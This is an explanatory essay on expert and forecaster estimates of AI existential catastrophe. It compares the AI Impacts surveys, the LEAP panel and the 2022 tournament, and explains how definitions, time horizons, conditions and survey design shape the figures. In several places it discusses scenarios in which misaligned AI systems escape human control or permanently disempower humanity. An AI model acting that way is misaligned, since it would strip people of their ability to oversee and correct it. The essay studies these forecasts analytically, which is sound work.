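# Will advanced AI be beneficial or catastrophic? Base rates, expert disagreement, and deciding under uncertainty

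## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software and prove theorems, and several companies want to build successors that outperform people at almost everything. Researchers, forecasters and company heads disagree about how that would turn out for humanity. Some expect longer lives and much faster economic growth, some expect people to lose control of the world or die out, and many consider both plausible. They often express the worry as a single probability, informally called p(doom).

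Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of the figures in circulation. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, with no date given. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". One person could hold all three estimates without contradiction, because they concern different events over different periods.

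### Which outcomes people mean

Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Permanent disempowerment is harder to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilization's direction and of any realistic way to regain it. People might still live in material comfort. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

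Whether human disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is debatable. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that Ord lets "humanity" include new kinds of moral agents that people might create. On that reading, a world controlled by AI systems that matter morally could still hold a great deal of value. Someone who thinks so can expect humans to lose control without expecting an existential catastrophe.

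People can talk past each other when they mean different things by "doom". A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagined an exchange in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives 5%. Alice means human disempowerment, while Bob means AI killing everyone. Bob also thinks disempowerment is about 95% likely, but he considers it an acceptable tradeoff for building AI. They expect nearly the same future but disagree about whether it is acceptable, which they never discuss.

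The best-known survey in the field is ambiguous in the same way. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low.

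Forecasting panels often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Such a catastrophe might not be existential, because the survivors could perhaps rebuild. If AI systems took over every important decision without killing anyone, that would be existential, but this definition would exclude it.

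The word "catastrophic" is also used for events far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks on a scale whose top level began at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has repeatedly surveyed experts, skilled forecasters and the US public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. A reader who hears only that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, and takes "disaster" to mean extinction, will be badly misled.

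Beneficial outcomes need the same sorting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the LEAP panel's estimates of benefits under slow and rapid AI progress. Under slow progress, the gains are fairly modest. US life expectancy rises from 79 to 85 years by 2100, and annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected a life expectancy of 95 years, 500,000 deaths from those diseases, and growth of 5% a year in advanced economies. At that rate an economy doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at the normal 2%. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more, which would double an economy about every seven years or faster. Yet the panel expected average life satisfaction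 worldwide to stay almost flat in every scenario, so someone who judges AI by how content people are could accept all these forecasts and still hesitate to call the result beneficial.

"Beneficial or catastrophic?" is a poor question when the possible outcomes vary this much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked respondents to divide 100% of probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and 64% put some probability on both extremes. The milder options included "on balance bad", which might describe a future with sharper inequality and heavier surveillance in which people still run their own affairs. Someone who thinks the technology is very powerful and its direction unsettled could reasonably give 40% to a golden age and 10% to extinction. Both can even happen in the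 same future, if decades of plenty end in a loss of control.

### Belief and measured frequency

If rain fell on 30 of the last 100 days that began with a certain pressure pattern, then 30% is a measured fact about those days. That is a frequency. A credence is a degree of belief which a person expresses as a probability, and nobody needs a run of past cases to have one. A lottery helps to pin it down. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% would be equally happy with a prize that depends on the event and with the same prize for drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. (For extinction the prize has to stay imaginary, since no one could collect it.)

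Every p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. Saeri and colleagues note that their own percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Much of the alarm in September 2026 came from people hearing statements of belief as frequencies. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An aircraft engineer could back such a number with tests and flight records, whereas inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Still, a researcher who sincerely gives 10% thinks the disaster is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

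Critics object that such numbers are made up, and in a sense they are. AI Impacts answers that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already rests on guesses about its benefits and harms, so people can only choose whether to state those guesses. That seems a fair defence of asking for a probability, but it gives no reason to trust the answer to two digits.

Frequencies can still constrain a credence where past cases exist. Suppose a family wonders whether its builder will finish a new kitchen on time. If 70 of the last 100 kitchens in the town ran late, the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in a set of past cases, is 70%. That set, here the 100 kitchens, is called the reference class. The family can start from 70% and adjust for what it knows about its own job. But if this builder has fitted 20 kitchens and 4 ran late, the family could start from 20% instead. The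 new kitchen belongs to both classes, and arithmetic can't settle which one to use. The choice is harder still for machines that outdo people at everything, because the available past cases are only distantly similar.

### One forecaster, eight answers

Even a person whose opinions never change has no single p(doom). Dana, an invented forecaster, has opinions about whether and when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI is the AI Impacts survey's term for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dana gives a 30% probability to rapid progress, with HLMI by 2035. She gives 60% to a later arrival, made up of 20% between 2035 and 2050, 30% between 2050 and 2100, and 10% after 2100. She gives the remaining 10% to HLMI never arriving.

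Dana thinks that if AI causes an existential catastrophe, it will happen soon after HLMI. She puts the chance at 20% if progress is rapid and at 5% if HLMI comes later, when people have had more time to prepare. Weighting each case by its probability gives an overall chance of 0.30 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 9%. If the question covers only the period up to 2050, just 20 of the 60 percentage points for later HLMI count, and the total is 6% + 1% = 7%.

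Her risk figures also average over what governments do. Whatever the pace of progress, she gives governments an even chance of responding effectively, for example by testing systems before release and stopping the dangerous ones. In the rapid case, she puts the risk at 6% if they do and 34% if they don't. In the later case, the figures are 2% and 8%.

| Question about an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Dana's answer |
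|---|---|
| By 2050? | 7% |
| By 2100? | 8.5% |
| Ever? | 9% |
| Ever, if HLMI arrives? | 10% |
| Ever, if progress is rapid? | 20% |
| Ever, if governments respond effectively? | 3% |
| Ever, if they do not? | 15% |
| Ever, if progress is rapid and they do not? | 34% |

A journalist could truthfully report Dana as an optimist at 3% or a pessimist at 34%. The last five rows are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat the number. If the journalist had asked only about extinction, every answer would have been the same or lower.

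Experts' forecasts also rise with the time horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe from AI rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and from 1% to 10% under rapid progress. Estimates also depend on which causes they count. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, but this covers only misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that their makers did not intend. The essay puts the chance that AI brings about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, which makes the total roughly four times the headline figure.

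The condition that people most often leave unstated is how they assume governments will respond. Saeri and colleagues did state it. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (on the million-deaths scale) over five years of business as usual, but only five stayed above 10% with pragmatic countermeasures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used the AI Impacts question but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The extra word may have led people to picture a world where no one steps in. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had advanced for two more years, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due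 to the word.

Conditional probabilities are the useful ones for anyone who has to act. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker learns little from a bare 20%, because it doesn't show whether any action would change it. They also warn against attributing all disagreement to wording, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about risk.

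### Summarising many answers

Suppose five forecasters answer the same question, with the date and conditions specified, and give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 116.1 / 5 = 23.2%. Both are correct, so a headline could report either. They differ because the answers are skewed, with most near zero, the lowest possible value, and one high enough to raise the mean substantially. If the highest forecast fell from 90% to 40%, the mean would fall to 13.2% and the median would not change. The median would also stay at 5% if the two highest forecasts both rose to 99%, so it doesn't show how worried the most worried forecasters are. Answers to the broadest extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are skewed in the same way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

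Neither summary shows how unsure each forecaster is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

### Who counts as an expert

"Experts" can refer to different groups. The AI Impacts survey goes to people who have published machine-learning research. They know the technology firsthand, but Grace and colleagues stress that they are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. Safety researchers have thought longest about how AI systems might go wrong. Many entered the field because they already considered the danger serious, so a poll of them partly reflects the views they arrived with.

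Company staff see systems before release, but they also have money and reputation at stake. It is not obvious how those interests affect what they say. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's warning as a communications blunder, while others saw it as fear marketing ahead of a stock-market listing. Economists study how earlier technologies spread and affected wages and growth, but they usually know less about how AI systems work internally.

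Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought them together with domain experts, who are considered experts because of their work on the subject rather than their forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part.

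HLMI does not exist yet, so no one in these groups has seen how it turns out. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days has a record that others can check. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A correct forecast of extinction could never be scored, because no one would be alive to score it.

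## How far apart are AI researchers?

The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the broadest extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave probabilities from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A single outlier at each end could produce that range, but the other answers also varied widely. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. Researchers who publish at the same conferences therefore disagree about whether the danger is a few percent at most or around one in five.

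The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts to divide their probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of about one in three. Only 170 people answered, and some of them came from specialist conferences on human-level AI, whose attendees were unlikely to be typical of the field. AI Impacts later put a similar question to everyone who had recently published at certain leading venues and whose contact details it could find, a much better defined group. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys each covered two conferences. In 2023 it covered six venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses.

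### Hope and fear in the same person

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then answer a five-part question about its long-run effect. The examples given were rapid growth in human flourishing for an extremely good outcome and human extinction for an extremely bad one.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like human extinction. Among the pessimists, who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and optimists made up about 33 of those 58 percentage points (48% of 68%). So most of the researchers who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely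 bad outcome still considered good outcomes more likely.

In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues found similarly mixed views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.9% of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 20.6% were simply positive.

Researchers have become somewhat less hopeful since the first AI Impacts survey. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Yet when AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

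### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, during the public argument over Coxon's resignation. The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

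| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The last two rows are for the broadest extinction question, which has no deadline and was new in 2022. Between 2023 and 2024, its mean rose by only about two points, but its median doubled because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question gave 10% or more. That was just under half, so the median fell on the next popular answer down, 5%. If another 3% or 4% of respondents had moved from 5% to 10%, the median would have jumped to 10% with almost everyone's opinion unchanged.

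AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the extinction question. Across all three versions in 2024, 1,489 people answered, and their mean answer was 18.2%. About 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. Comparing that 26% with a 2023 result, in which one in ten respondents gave 25% or more, would greatly exaggerate the change, because the 2023 figure comes from the five-part question, which tends to draw lower answers.

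Researchers were also divided over how fast AI should advance. In 2024, 34% said a faster pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. The total for "slower" was almost unchanged from 35% in 2023, but the share choosing "much slower", which is included in that total, rose from 5% to 9%.

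All these answers were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them. They predate most of the events people were arguing about in September 2026, so they can't show how those events changed researchers' minds.

### How much the wording matters

The survey's largest inconsistency is between its dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour. HLMI is defined by tasks, while full automation of labour (the second row in the table) means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so reaching the first milestone should mean reaching the second, or nearly so. Yet the 2024 respondents put them 56 years apart, and in every earlier survey the gap was more than 60 years.

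Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions produced such different dates. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about practical obstacles. Some respondents may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question asked only whether machines could do the work. Someone citing this survey for the date by which researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything could choose either 2042 or 2098.

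The form of the question also shifts the dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put it 17 years away. It asked others for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years.

Answers about extinction are steadier, but they have a different flaw. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question, and the 2023 results were as follows.

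| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. A terrorist group might use an obedient system to design a virus, for instance. The third version therefore describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower probability, but respondents gave it a higher one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the means of groups this size. Naming a specific cause probably makes the catastrophe easier to imagine, and people tend to rate vivid events as more likely.

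The five-part question seems to lower the mean instead. In 2023 its mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, a little over half the mean for the broadest extinction question, even though respondents had to assume HLMI would exist. The median was 5% for both questions. Respondents may assign less probability to the last category because their five numbers must add up to 100%.

A more radical worry is that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. In a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower if they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to explain its own results. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1. It would also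 be odd if 5% were a confused way of writing a tiny number while the many answers of 10% and 50% were sincere. And researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not.

I would not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%, since a change in the question's wording can produce it. But a typical respondent gives an outcome as bad as extinction a several percent chance, and that general finding is much harder to explain away.

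### Who answers and who declines

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

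AI Impacts also separately analyzed respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they were not promoting a cause. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's, which is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure.

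It does less to rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions. AI Impacts invited people to explain their refusals in 2024, but only 12 did. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

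In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%, so a fairly modest difference between the two groups would be enough to change the result. But even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of everyone contacted would still have done so. The finding that a large minority of researchers take the danger seriously is therefore more robust than the exact median.

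Some known imbalances in who responded skew the results in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

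Dietterich's main complaint was that many of the questions were framed from an "AI-doomer" perspective and required people to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair description of the five-part question, but the extinction questions don't require that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Answers were higher for the version that mentions loss of control, which suggests he was right that the mechanism matters.

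Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. The missing conferences are still a gap, because nobody can tell from the survey how the researchers who publish there would have responded.

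Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risks from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She also argued that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The funders clearly have an interest in the subject, and her reply doesn't settle whether that influenced the choice of questions. But AI Impacts has published the wording and the data, so anyone can check them.

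### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

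The category for existential risk may be too narrow, since the team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Even if no answer was counted twice, the three categories would total only 8.4%. In the same survey, 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

Some readers took this as a refutation of AI Impacts. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes further than the survey question allows. A homeowner asked what worries them most about their house may well say damp, even though they also insure it against fire. Similarly, a researcher can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

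In 2024, the AI Impacts respondents gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or similar disempowerment, but 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. Only 43% to 46% said the same of scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals. In both surveys, most researchers didn't put extinction at the top of their list of concerns, though the London survey didn't include a question about how likely they thought it was.

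O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own results show disagreement that a median would hide. Just over half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at every kind of task, is inevitable, while a quarter disagreed. About 5% of those who considered it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

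The London survey is larger than any AI Impacts survey, but non-response is probably a bigger problem for it. The team invited 99,516 people and offered them no payment. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analysed come to about 4% of those invited.

### Other groups, other answers

Smaller surveys of researchers have mostly found more optimists than pessimists. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any AI Impacts survey. Among 327 computational linguists surveyed in 2022, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out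 nuclear war. The 36% can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because respondents judged only whether one was plausible.

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection probably raises these figures, as in any poll of safety researchers, because people who focus on present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would rarely attend such an event. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to what safety leaders believe, but a poor guide to what AI researchers in general would believe if they studied the question.

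An expert could agree with every five-year estimate in the study by Saeri and colleagues and still consider extinction practically impossible. The estimates look even more alarming, but the study's threshold for a catastrophe was very low (a million deaths, for example). Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment were among the few risks that stayed above 10% even with countermeasures, and few people would expect them to end humanity.

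For a more recent poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a month of alarming headlines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Support for a slowdown may have grown since 2024, when a third preferred a slower pace. But the questions differ, and with 103 people even a perfectly random sample could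 be off by about ten points either way.

The highest risk estimates in the news come from individuals. In September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Others avoided numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

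Like these statements, the estimates from Hinton and Hubinger each show that a well-informed person holds the view, but not how common it is. Palisade acknowledges that its interviews are unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

Company researchers have given conflicting hints about how to read their public statements. Coxon claimed, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express more fear in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her interview to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

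Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' 2024 survey results, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. As a result, the typical opinion is hardest to establish for the people who see the most advanced systems first.

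## What do trained forecasters and expert panels expect?

AI Impacts respondents answer once, alone, and face no penalty for carelessness. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a slower exercise, a tournament called the XPT, which lasted from June to October and offered superforecasters and domain experts prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the two groups would converge by talking to each other, but their forecasts hardly moved.

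### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants made their forecasts in four stages, first working alone and then revising them in teams, which also wrote up the main arguments on each side. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward the people who turn out to be right, but that doesn't work for a question about 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who guessed most accurately scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also do well at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they also do well at forecasting decades ahead.

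Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians for AI. They come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Median probability in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

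The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high. Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than nearly all of it. Those who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little reason to use the resources needed to kill them.

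The two groups also differed about the risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People easily mistake these totals for the AI figures. Ezra Karger, who led the study, made this mistake when speaking from memory to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

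In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratio between their median estimates was nearly the same for both. Experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a factor of about seven. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a good part of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI. It may reflect who becomes a specialist in catastrophes, or who agrees to spend months forecasting them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The groups gave similar answers on questions with plenty of past data, such as those about global warming or the World Health Organization's declarations of emergencies.

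Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Although the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of these risks.

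In that follow-up survey, participants also estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The gap between the groups shrank from a factor of nine to just over two, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive and how soon any disaster would follow. The follow-up didn't define extinction, so these figures are a little less exact than those in the table.

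### Why debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been examining the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon show they were wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

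Practical problems may also have kept participants from converging. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the tournament spread its discussions too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the arguments by the time it came. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. But more time would probably not have been enough to produce agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a later project in which 22 people discussed only AI, at much greater length, and converged very little.

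The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, most of them didn't change their forecasts.

The reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, don't settle which group to trust. The best scorers in both groups were less worried than their peers. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24%. But that top fifth of experts was only five people. And superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another's forecasts, which may show only that they belong to a small community whose members have talked to each other a great deal. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups have been about equally accurate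 so far, based on 38 shorter-range questions.

### The spread inside each group

Members of each group disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters, the highest probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Roughly half of the superforecasters gave probabilities between zero and 0.38%, and even these differed by many factors of ten.

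Apart from two very low outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty, so hardly anyone can have thought 3% summed up the group's opinion. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

Large ratios between very small probabilities matter less than they seem to, because someone who gives one in a million and someone who gives one in a trillion would agree about almost every practical question. The AI experts' range for 2100 is narrower as a ratio but matters much more, because a person at 0.1% and a person at 90% would want very different actions.

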